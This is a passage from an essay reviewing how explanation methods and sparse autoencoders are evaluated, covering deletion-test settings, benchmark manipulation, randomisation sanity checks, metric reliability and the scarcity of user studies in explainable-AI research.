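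For images, researchers have tried to design neural networks that people can read. Rudin helped to develop ProtoPNet, the patch-matching network that Hesse and colleagues tested on cartoon birds. The network does compute its matches, so its explanation is faithful in one sense. But only about half of the matches were between the same body parts, so a person who reads a match as "this wing looks like that wing" will often be wrong.

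Rudin's argument from noise is most convincing for tables of messy records about people or equipment. Nobody has built a scorecard that can write software or hold a conversation, so developers of language models can't yet choose a readable model over an equally good unreadable one. A new scorecard also can't explain decisions that a bank has already made with a black box, so an applicant who wants to contest one needs an explanation of the old model.

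## How much the choice of test decides which method wins

Two explanation methods can both be right about a model and still swap places when a tester changes one setting. Take a model with two features:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂

For the input (1, 4), the output is 3 + 4 = 7. Method A ranks features by slope, which is how much the output rises when a feature goes up by 1. The slopes are 3 and 1, so A puts x₁ first. Method B ranks features by slope times value, which is how much each one adds to the output. That gives 3 and 4, so B puts x₂ first.

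A tester now runs the first round of a deletion test, replacing each method's top feature with a filler value. The winner is the method that makes the output fall further from 7.

| Filler values | Output without x₁ (A's choice) | Output without x₂ (B's choice) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 0 + 4 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 | B |
| The averages, 0 and 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 3 + 3 = 6 | A |

B loses in the second row because x₂ is 4, close to its average of 3, so replacing it with the average makes little difference. Zero and the average are both common fillers, so the inventor of either method could report a win without saying anything false.

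### Searching for a favourable setting

Wickstrøm and colleagues looked for such reversals in real image models. They compared three attribution methods. Saliency uses the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network, dividing the output among the parts of each layer until it reaches the pixels. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from many altered copies of the input. On the MNIST digits, changing the filler from random noise to blurring gave these scores, where lower is better:

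| Method | Noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP overtakes both of its rivals, although nothing about the model or the explanations has changed.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched for favourable settings. They allowed three sizes for the groups of pixels, three fillers, and importance scores with or without normalisation, which makes 18 combinations. All of these options are common in practice, so a reviewer would have little reason to question any of them.

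They define two kinds of manipulation. *Intra-manipulation* means searching for the combination of settings that gives a single method its best score. On a set of chest X-rays, this improved saliency's score from 23.28 to 4.23 (lower is better). These scores can't be compared between methods because each may come from different settings, but a dishonest author could still print a tuned score next to a rival's untuned one.

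*Inter-manipulation* is harder to spot because every method faces the same test. The search looks for the combination that most improves the chosen method's score relative to its rivals' scores. On the chest X-rays, it could make any of the three methods win:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (standard settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
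| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

The search was less successful elsewhere, so the settings can decide the winner but don't always. Three of eight attempts across four datasets succeeded in promoting a method that had not won under the standard settings. On ImageNet photographs, saliency scored best whichever method the search was meant to promote.

The choice of filler alone can change the ranking a great deal. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, ranked twelve sources of heatmaps, three of them controls, using black, white and two kinds of random filler. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of sources in the same order and 0 when they do so for half the pairs. For the deletion test on single pixels,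 some pairs of fillers gave a τ below 0.2. Twelve sources make 66 pairs, so a τ of 0.2 means that roughly 26 of them change order when the filler changes. A version of the test that removes square patches was much more stable, with a τ above 0.85 for every pair of fillers.

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods at every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. A method can then come first only if it does well under many settings. On their scale, where 0 is best, LRP averaged 0.29 across all the datasets, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41. The ranks varied so much between settings that the difference between LRP and Kernel SHAP means little. Saliency has the worst average rank on ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with its having the best score in every ImageNet comparison they print.

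Averaging across settings takes a lot of computing, and somebody still has to choose the settings. A badly chosen list could even leave more room for manipulation. The ranks also depend on which methods are included, so they can't be compared across tasks.

The two-feature example shows a further problem with averaging ranks across fillers. A and B each win once, so their average ranks are equal, but the two fillers are suited to different questions. Someone who wants to know what makes this input unusual has a good reason to use the result from filling with averages and ignore the result from filling with zero. Averaging over settings makes sense when nobody has a reason to prefer one setting, but a stated purpose often provides such a reason.

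### Metrics that repeat a method's own calculation

B's win with zero as the filler was no accident. If a tester replaces feature i of a linear model with the filler bᵢ, the output falls by

wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the slope and xᵢ the feature's value. When the filler is zero, this is wᵢxᵢ, which is exactly what B calculates. B therefore can't lose the first round, whatever the slopes and values are, as long as higher scores mean bigger falls. A method that calculated wᵢ(xᵢ − average) would have the same advantage when the filler is the average.

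Researchers have found the same problem in metrics that they use on real models. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, discuss PGI, the OpenXAI metric that alters an explanation's top features. They state that a tester who defines the alterations in the right way can make PGI reproduce SHAP or LIME exactly, and so give that method a perfect score. They don't spell out the construction, but the definition of a Shapley value suggests how it would work for SHAP:

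1. Put the features in a random order and replace them with fillers one at a time.
2. Record how much the output changes when feature i goes.
3. Repeat this for many orders and average the changes for feature i.

With the same fillers, this average is the feature's Shapley value. A tester who treats it as the correct importance will find SHAP correct, apart from sampling error. Yeh and colleagues proved that several methods are each optimal for some version of infidelity, so a tester who uses one of those versions will likewise favor the method that is optimal for it.

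This is not always a fault. For an engineer who wants to know what the model would do if a sensor read zero, the fall in the output is the right thing to measure. But the engineer can set the reading to zero and run the model. A win on such a test shows that a method has done its own calculation accurately, without showing whether anyone needed that calculation.

Milder versions of the problem are easy to miss. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 explanation methods on models that read documents such as forms and receipts. Occlusion did best overall. It slides a window over the document, replaces what is inside with fillers, and records how the output changes. Most of the faithfulness metrics also replace parts of the document and record the change, and they used the same fillers as the methods, so Occlusion's procedure was very close to the test itself.

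That can't be the whole explanation for the ranking. A method that reads off the model's attention weights, and never replaces anything, also came near the top for faithfulness. Saifullah and colleagues also chose their fillers by a sensible rule that did not involve the explanation methods. They replaced random parts of the documents and kept the fillers that hurt the model's performance least. They reasoned that all fillers remove information, so any extra damage probably comes from giving the model strange inputs. It would still be useful to test whether Occlusion keeps its lead when the metrics use different fillers from the methods.

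Rawal and colleagues avoid fillers. Their metric, AXE, takes the features that an explanation rates highest and finds the real inputs most similar to the original on those features alone. The explanation scores well if the model's outputs for these neighbours predict its output for the original input. This protects against one kind of cheating, in which a discriminatory model gives unbiased outputs on the artificial inputs that many explanation methods use.

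AXE, however, can favour explanations that name features the model ignores. Suppose a bank's model uses income and ignores postcode, but people with similar incomes live in the same places. Applicants with similar postcodes will then tend to get similar decisions, so an explanation that names postcode could score well. Inventors of metrics can also choose their own tests, just as inventors of methods can. Rawal and colleagues compare nine metrics against three principles that they proposed themselves, and only AXE satisfies all three.

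### How far the metrics agree

An author's choice of metric would matter little if different metrics usually ranked methods the same way. Simplicity and faithfulness metrics need not agree, because a short explanation can be false, but disagreement among metrics that are all supposed to measure faithfulness is more serious.

In DocXEval, Saifullah and colleagues calculated rank correlations between metrics across eight datasets and four models, with fairly encouraging results. Five faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with one another, and a sixth correlated moderately with them, at around 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity showed no correlation with the rest. Monotonicity checks whether the model's confidence keeps rising as important parts return to the input. Its score was nearly always zero, because one small dip is enough to fail. Infidelity gave almost every method the same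 score. Rankings of methods on these documents by either metric would therefore be mostly noise.

Stassin and colleagues found much less agreement on photographs. No two faithfulness metrics correlated significantly across all the models and datasets they tried. DocXEval's design may explain part of the difference, because nearly all its metrics divide the document into the same parts and use the same fillers. Metrics that share these choices are likely to agree more often, even if the choices are poor.

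Agreement was also modest in Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They propose to judge an explanation by rebuilding the model's predictions from it. For each feature, they read the size of its effect from the explanation, add up the effects, and check how closely the total matches the model's output on new data. They ranked four methods in this way and compared the result with five older metrics:

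| Older metric | Average rank correlation with the new one |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.452 |
| Infidelity | 0.433 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.035 |
| Sparseness | 0.012 |
| Complexity | 0.003 |

The first two metrics are both meant to measure faithfulness. With four methods, we would get a correlation of 0.4 if the winner on one metric came third on the other and the remaining methods kept their order. So an author can easily have a choice of winners even between metrics meant to measure the same thing.

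Some of this disagreement comes from metrics that don't work. Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the effects within each explanation, so that a high income might get the effect that belonged to a low one, and checked whether each metric scored the original better than the shuffled version. Faithfulness correlation did so 99.8 percent of the time, but infidelity did so only 34.7 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

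But even with a sound metric, the winner can also change when the data change. One of the four methods, the partial dependence plot (PDP), shows the model's average prediction for each value of a feature. Selbæk and Hammer prove that adding up these plots gives the best possible summary of its kind when the features are independent. On five artificial datasets with independent features, SHAP lost to PDP every time, though only by 0.005 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On 13 real datasets, where features are usually related, SHAP won 12 times and led by an average of 0.096. An inventor of PDP could have chosen independent features just because they are easy to generate, and reported a true result that is misleading for most real data.

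### Whether authors profit from the choice

This shows that authors could gain from choosing their own test, but not how often they do. The best evidence on that comes from bioinformatics and statistics, where several teams have compared a method's results in the paper that introduced it with its results elsewhere.

Buchka and colleagues, who found that newer methods for genetic data won far more often in their own papers than in neutral ones, also counted the separate comparisons within each paper. Many papers contain several, each looking at a different aspect of performance. The newer method won 83.2 percent of these comparisons in the paper that introduced it and 61.2 percent in neutral papers, a gap of about 22 percentage points, compared with 30 for the overall rankings. The two counts cover slightly different sets of methods, but they suggest that authors do publish some comparisons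 that their own method loses, which a reader who looks only at the overall winner would miss.

Buchka and colleagues count a paper as neutral about two methods even if it promotes a third. *The self-assessment trap* (2011), a Simply Statistics blog post, gives an example of why this works. At a series of talks about matching short pieces of DNA to a genome, every speaker showed a table with their own method in first place and a program called Bowtie in second. The tables were useless for choosing between the speakers' methods, but together they were good evidence that Bowtie was the best. Readers of papers on explanation methods can likewise ignore the new method and look at how its rivals rank. This is less reliable if all the papers use the same faulty metric, or if a test that suits the new method also suits a similar rival.

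A method may do better in its own paper than in later ones for reasons other than its authors' bias. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) investigated such reasons in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* by swapping tests between papers. For each of two tasks in biostatistics, they took two methods, reproduced the results in each method's paper, and then ran each method on the test from the other paper. Three of the four methods did worse on the other paper's test.

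One task was to sort cancer patients into groups using several kinds of molecular data. The tests in the two papers were strikingly different:

- The paper that introduced PINSPlus used 34 public datasets and three competing methods.
- The paper that introduced NEMO used 10 datasets from the same source and nine competing methods.
- Only one competitor appeared in both papers, and the two teams ran it with different settings.

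When Nießl and colleagues also changed the datasets, competitors and scoring rules separately, changing the datasets caused most of the loss in performance. This could be because authors pick data that suit their method, or because they test on the kind of data they know and built the method for. Authors' greater expertise with their own method may also play a part. Four methods are too few to say how common each cause is. They may also be unusually good cases, since Nießl and colleagues rejected most of the papers they considered for lack of public code that reproduced the results.

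None of these studies covers explanation methods. A similar study could take each method's rank from neutral comparisons such as DocXEval, but it would also need the method's rank against the same rivals in the paper that introduced it. A paper that introduces a method does not always rank it first. Selbæk and Hammer, for example, tested whether their new metric could recognise damaged explanations, and it came second to faithfulness correlation, with an average of 96.7 percent correct against 98.0. They say their metric is no better than the best existing one.

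### Deliberate selection and honest flexibility

Any benchmark requires choices that no theory settles. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a study that used 18 datasets to compare 13 methods for predicting patients' survival. Its researchers had to decide which datasets to include, which of two performance measures to treat as the main one, what score to give a method when it crashed, and how to combine the results into one ranking. Each decision had several reasonable options.

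Choosing one of them is honest, and so is changing a measure that turns out to be meaningless, provided that the researchers explain the change. Selbæk and Hammer similarly dropped a dataset because one extreme result dominated every average. They reported the decision and pointed out that it removed evidence for their own theory as well as noise. Researchers go wrong when they try several options and keep the one that gives the result they hoped for. Nießl and colleagues think that very few intend to cheat, but that even honest researchers can deceive themselves.

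Readers usually can't tell from a published paper whether the authors chose their settings before or after seeing the results, but reruns could reveal a pattern across many papers. Suppose an independent team collected 100 papers that introduced a feature attribution method and used a deletion test, and reran each comparison under the same 18 combinations of settings. If the authors had chosen their settings without regard to the result, then in about 50 papers the published setting would favour the new method more than the typical setting does. If this happened in 90 papers, it would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

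Such a result could still have innocent explanations. Some of the 18 settings might not suit a method's stated purpose, so people who don't know which method is new should first remove those. Authors may also have developed their method while testing it on the published setting, which would fit the method to that test. Swapping tests between papers, as Nießl and colleagues did for biostatistics, would help measure this effect. Changing the data, the fillers and the metric one at a time would show which of them matters most.

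Even then, readers couldn't tell from the reruns whether authors had deliberately chosen a favorable test or deceived themselves. To make that clear, authors would have to publish and justify their choice of data, metric and settings before seeing any results. They could still change the plan later, but readers would know what had changed and could ask for the scores from the original plan.

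## Whether scores can tell a real explanation from a random one

A score of 0.90 means little until we know what a worthless explanation would get on the same test. To find out, the tester scores a random control, which is an explanation with no learned content. If the control also gets 0.90, the score is no evidence that the real explanation contains any insight, however sensible it looks. OpenXAI used arbitrary importance scores as a control of this kind.

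A tester can also keep the explanation method unchanged and randomise the model's weights. This erases everything the model learned from its training data, so a method that reveals what the model learned should then produce a different explanation.

### Heatmaps of untrained networks

For explanation methods, this kind of control goes back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). In one test, they replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and checked how much the heatmap changed. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, though it could only guess on new images. They point out that if a heatmap stayed the same after someone randomly reassigned the diagnoses for a set of CT scans, it could not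 have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions. Guided Backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient method makes cleaner pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

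With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. A related method, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, shows why the outline remains. The background pixels of an MNIST digit are black, which is stored as zero, so their scores are always zero and the digit stands out whether or not the network has learned anything.

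Later researchers kept the principle but found faults in the test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that an MNIST image contains only the digit, so heatmaps of a trained and an untrained network may both correctly highlight it. In one of the tasks they designed to avoid this problem, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the object from a particular group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs with an untrained network but only the espresso with the trained one, so it passed. Plain gradients also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between the methods people use.

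*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that the test favours noisy heatmaps. A method passes if its heatmaps before and after the model's weights are randomised are dissimilar, and two heatmaps of pure noise are about as dissimilar as possible. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the model. Randomising the weights may also make the gradients noisier, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021).

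The randomisation test also changes the network less than it seems to, because the lower layers still work as before when only the top ones are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so a faithful heatmap has to leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also ran a deletion test that blurred the deleted parts of the image, and Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients. They advise against using the randomisation test to rank methods.

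Some methods need only a small change to pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes one that compares the gradients for all possible labels, instead of using only the chosen label, and sets irrelevant pixels to zero. Passing the test doesn't show whether this makes the heatmaps more accurate or only more sensitive to the weights.

### SAEs trained on random language models

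An SAE is supposed to find concepts that a language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether the usual scores would reveal that a language model had learned nothing. They took models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

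- the ordinary trained model
- the model with random weights that had the same average and spread as the trained ones (in one variant, they kept the learned vectors that represent each input token, which is a word or piece of a word)
- the model as it was before training began
- a noise control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice

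They tested 100 directions from each SAE with a form of automated interpretation. A language model read a description of each direction and some highlighted tokens, then judged whether those tokens had activated the direction. Perfect answers score 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

For the largest model they tested, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5. Reconstruction scores were also similar. The randomised versions did relatively badly in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Earlier researchers had found that such scores separated trained from random models with a single layer, so scores that pass this check on a small model may still fail it on a large one.

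The likely reason is that a random network still turns the same word into a similar vector each time. An SAE can then learn a direction that is active on the word "serendipity", and the description "the word serendipity" will predict its activity very well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activity spread across different tokens. In the trained models, directions in later layers covered more tokens, as one would expect of a concept like contract law. In the randomised models, they stayed tied to one or a few tokens, a difference the standard scores did not capture.

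A high average score for descriptions can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. The SAEs may have described the random networks correctly, since even these networks preserve information about which word is which. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility, and they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. They began with artificial activations whose true composition they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. They trained four SAE designs with the ideal settings of 3,200 directions with 20 active at a time.

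When some true directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and almost all of those they found were among the most common. TopK recovered 43 percent.

Despite these failures, the task was probably possible. In a second version of the experiment, where all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, but still explained about 67 percent of the variance. With so many directions in only 100 dimensions, many wrong combinations can approximate the same activation, and a reconstruction score doesn't penalise them.

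Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. An SAE has two main sets of weights. The decoder holds the directions, and the encoder determines how active each direction is on a given input. The researchers made three controls:

- *Frozen decoder*: the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
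- *Frozen encoder*: random weights determine what activates each direction, but the activation thresholds and the directions themselves are learned.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the encoder learns, and each direction may move a limited distance from its random starting point.

The main experiments used Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 directions per SAE. The best control scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. On finding a labelled concept with one direction (sparse probing) the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, and on editing facts 0.73 and 0.72. These figures make the controls look stronger than any one of them was, because different controls came first on different measures. The results for the BatchTopK design show this:

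| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The lowest plausible score is about 0.5 on both sparse probing and editing. Guessing scores 0.50 on probing. The editing score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On another model, Llama-3-8B, one control explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.50 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The frozen decoder's score of 0.55 is therefore close to no success.

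The trained SAEs did significantly better than the controls in all 30 reconstruction comparisons, 21 of 30 probing comparisons, and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama. So training usually helps, but often by less than one would expect if the scores measured how well an SAE had learned meaningful concepts.

### Was the strongest control really random?

The soft-frozen decoder came closest to the trained SAE on reconstruction and editing, but it is also the control with the most freedom to learn. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This sounds strict, but it allows a turn of about 37 degrees. A direction could become

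d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is its random starting point and u is any direction at right angles to r. If u is the direction for a real concept, d has a similarity of 0.6 with that concept. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions usually have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so d would contain a great deal of learned information.

Korznikov and colleagues anticipate this objection. They observed that after 5 percent of training, most directions in an ordinary SAE had also barely turned from their random starting points. The SAE already explained 80 percent of the variance by then, compared with 86 percent at the end. They also calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting close enough to a given concept to reach it exactly. The calculation is correct, but a direction can be useful without matching a concept exactly.

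Their best answer is an experiment that raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95. The variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so these two scores don't depend much on how far the directions can move. But even at 0.95, a direction can reach a similarity of 0.31 with a concept, and the encoder can still learn.

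Probing and automated interpretation depend only on when a direction is active, which the encoder decides. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn this, so the frozen encoder is the better control for these two measures, and it did worse. Only about 30 percent of its directions scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. On probing, its score of 0.64 was still more than 60 percent of the way from guessing to the trained SAE's 0.72. A random encoder can do this because the language model's activations already contain information about the concept, and some of the 73,728 random ways of reading them will pick it up.

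The soft-frozen control is best described as a partly trained SAE, so its results can't show that a random SAE would do as well. The experiments are still good evidence that high scores on these measures don't establish that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training all three controls alongside any new design, repeating the runs with different random seeds, and looking at the gap on each measure separately.

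### Whether the scores can compare two SAEs

Chanin, who describes his audit of SAEBench as complementary to this work, asked whether SAEBench's metrics are steady and accurate enough to show which of two SAEs is better. He co-authored SAEBench, so its failures are inconvenient for him. He ran three checks on six of the metrics.

For the first check, Chanin ran each metric five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. Some scores hardly changed, but the score for targeted probe perturbation with 50 directions deleted varied by 23 percent of its average. For sparse probing on one direction, with one run per SAE, two SAEs' scores have to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues' main probing result showed a gap of about 0.03 between the trained SAE and the best control, though the researchers averaged over three runs.

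Chanin also scored SAEs repeatedly during training, when scores on a useful metric should generally rise. Scores on targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal fell over training when the tests deleted 500 directions, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Spurious correlation removal scores also fell at the standard setting of 10 directions for two of the four SAEs in one experiment.

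The last check used artificial activations with 16,384 known directions, some of them arranged in hierarchies, the way "capital L" belongs under "the letter L". Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and built one perfect SAE from the known directions. At its standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 directions deleted, its correlation with the true quality of the SAEs was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. At its standard setting, targeted probe perturbation was almost uncorrelated with one measure of true quality and negatively correlated with another. Chanin recommends abandoning both metrics.

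Researchers mostly want to compare SAEs that differ in one detail, and even the better metrics did poorly on these comparisons. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random seeds. On several metrics, including sparse probing with one direction, a different variant won with each seed. A team that trained each variant once could have published any of these winners in good faith. Only 7 of 34 scores differed between the variants by more than chance could easily explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

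The metrics also ranked the SAEs differently. The rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 when the SAEs were very different, but 0.08 for the four similar variants. Among those variants, the ranking on one metric barely predicted the ranking on another.

The most reliable metric was sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing. It uses 113 datasets where the original uses 5, so the peculiarities of any one dataset matter less. It also chooses its classifiers' settings by testing them on data held back from training. It distinguished the very different SAEs well, but with 16 directions, a different one of the similar variants still scored highest for each seed.

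Chanin could not test automated interpretation or fact editing against known directions, because both need real text, and the training experiments used only one language model. Sparse probing did track true quality on the artificial data, but with 16 directions nearly every trained SAE scored above 99 percent on the simplest questions, so the metric could not separate good SAEs from better ones.

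### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. A test with a 5 percent false alarm rate, applied to 10,000 regions, will flag about 500 of them even if none are active.

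Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a language model whose weights were entirely random. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and found patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. A standard correction for the number of tests would remove these correlations. But a simple classifier could also predict the sentiment from the activations, and the correction would not solve that problem. A random network preserves some information about which words it received, so the prediction can be real even though the network has not worked out the sentiment.

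They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with an error, a margin of uncertainty and rivals to rule out. Researchers would first state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E[D(model's answer, e's answer)]

where D measures the difference between the two answers and E is the average over the questions. For a circuit, a question might be what the model would output if everything outside the circuit were switched off.

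The next step is to test the explanation against other hypotheses about what produced the result. Comparing the real model with a fully random network tests whether training mattered at all, while randomising one block of layers tests whether that block mattered. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, rotate the activations at random, or use a partly trained model. These tests can take little compute. If a tool scores higher on the real model than on each of 20 randomised ones, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent.

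Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations can all clear it. Suppose a model has two separate routes for recalling that Paris is in France, and either is enough by itself. A circuit containing just one of them, whichever it is, reproduces the behaviour perfectly and will beat any random circuit. A researcher who finds one route and stops will report it as the mechanism, even though removing it changes nothing because the other route still works. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all the explanations that fit, or to run further tests that distinguish between them, such as disabling both routes together.

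Their framework lets researchers choose questions that favour their own explanation, but requires them to state the choice so that readers can object to it. They exempt exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses, but not tests of practical usefulness, since a tool can also seem useful by chance if nobody compares it with a control.

### Metrics that notice the difference

Some newer metrics do separate trained SAEs from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses image models and photographs that people had already labelled, for example with the colours and patterns of a bird's body parts. Its matching score pairs each label with the directions whose activity best agrees with it. A few directions can share a label, since an SAE may split "striped belly" into one direction for stripes and another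 for bellies.

A direction might match "striped belly" only because striped birds tend to sit on branches. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the same bird with a plain belly and a striped one. The directions for "striped" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. Their second metric, TAPAScore, is

TAPAScore = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

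where each Δ is the average change in whether the matched directions are active. If "striped" switches on in 40 percent of the pairs and "plain" switches off in 30 percent, with no changes the other way, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

With an untrained SAE or random activations, the matching score dropped clearly and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three older metrics were less reliable. One barely changed, one changed on only one of the two datasets, and one was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

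This is encouraging, but Klotz and colleagues chose both the new metrics and the check those metrics passed. Their control was also completely untrained, so it was easier to beat than the partly trained SAEs that caused problems in language models. The two metrics can also disagree. For the TopK design on bird photographs, larger SAEs matched the labels better but responded less reliably when the image changed. Because both metrics start from human labels, they can't measure whether an SAE found a concept that nobody labeled.

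### What beating a random control proves

A clear win over a control shows that the score depends on something the control lacks. What the control lacks depends on what the tester randomised, so a win over one kind of control can't substitute for a win over another. Heap and colleagues randomised the language model but kept the text and the network's architecture the same, so a win would have pointed to the model's training. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model, so a win over their controls points to what the SAE learned about that model.

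Scoring better than a random explanation doesn't show that an explanation is true. Suppose a method finds the correct importance of every feature in a bank's model and then reverses the signs, so that income appears to count against an applicant when it counts in her favour. The reversed explanation still changes whenever the model's weights change, so it passes Adebayo and colleagues' test as well as the correct one does. A tester would catch the error by raising the applicant's income and running the model again.

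An explanation that scores no better than a control isn't necessarily false. The control may have been allowed to learn, the task may have had the same correct answer for a random model, or the metric may be too noisy to detect a real difference. Until someone finds out which, the score isn't evidence for the method.

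## Whether a good score means that a user is helped

An explanation can score higher than every random control without helping the person who reads it. An explanation's uplift is how much better a person does a task with it than without it. Suppose doctors diagnose 70 percent of patients correctly on their own, 80 percent when they also see a model's prediction, and 81 percent when they see the prediction and an explanation. The explanation's uplift is one percentage point, but in a study without the prediction-only condition, it would appear to be eleven.

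*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) points out a flaw in a study of five anaesthetists, who had to spot the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The study compared how well they did when given both a model's predictions and SHAP explanations with how well they did when given neither. The result is good evidence that the system as a whole helped, but it doesn't show whether the explanations contributed.

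### How often researchers test explanations on people

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from their twelve conferences for words such as "explain" and "interpret", then read the main text of each relevant paper. Of the 312 that introduced an explanation method, 22 percent included a user study, and 23 percent of those, or about 16 papers, used experts in the field concerned. Numerical evaluation became slightly more common over the years, but the share of papers with a user study stayed around a fifth.

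Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. A narrower search for phrases such as "user test" or "human feedback" left 253. Three people scored each of these and found some form of human study in 128, or 0.7 percent of the original 18,254.

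The 0.7 percent is probably too low. The narrower search looked for a word like "user" just before a word from a short list. That list includes "test" and "interview" but not "study", so the search would miss an abstract that mentions only "a user study". It would also miss any experiment that the abstract leaves out. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would only raise the figure to 7 percent. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, the figure was 11 percent.

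Many of the 128 human studies were also weak. Thirteen papers do not report how many people took part. Many others only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them choose between its explanation and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. Neither approach shows that the explanations helped anyone do a task better. Suh and colleagues accept that some work needs no human study, such as research that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries that experts can check directly.

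### Predicting what the model will do

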